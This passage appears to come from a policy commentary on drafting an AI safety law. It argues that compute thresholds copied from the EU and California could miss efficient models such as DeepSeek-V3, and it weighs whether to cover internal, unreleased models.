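The drafters would have to choose the computing threshold carefully, because one copied from abroad could miss some of the models that most need testing. Chinese developers are good at building strong models with limited computing power. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open-weight models in the world when it came out, but it fell below both thresholds. It uses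 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by a common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Paragraph 1 therefore also covers models that perform as well as those above the threshold.

Paragraph 3 would probably meet the most resistance, because it covers models that companies have not released. Regulators could drop internal use from a first version and still cover chatbots and published weights. That version would be easier to pass, but it would leave internal models uncovered, as they are now.
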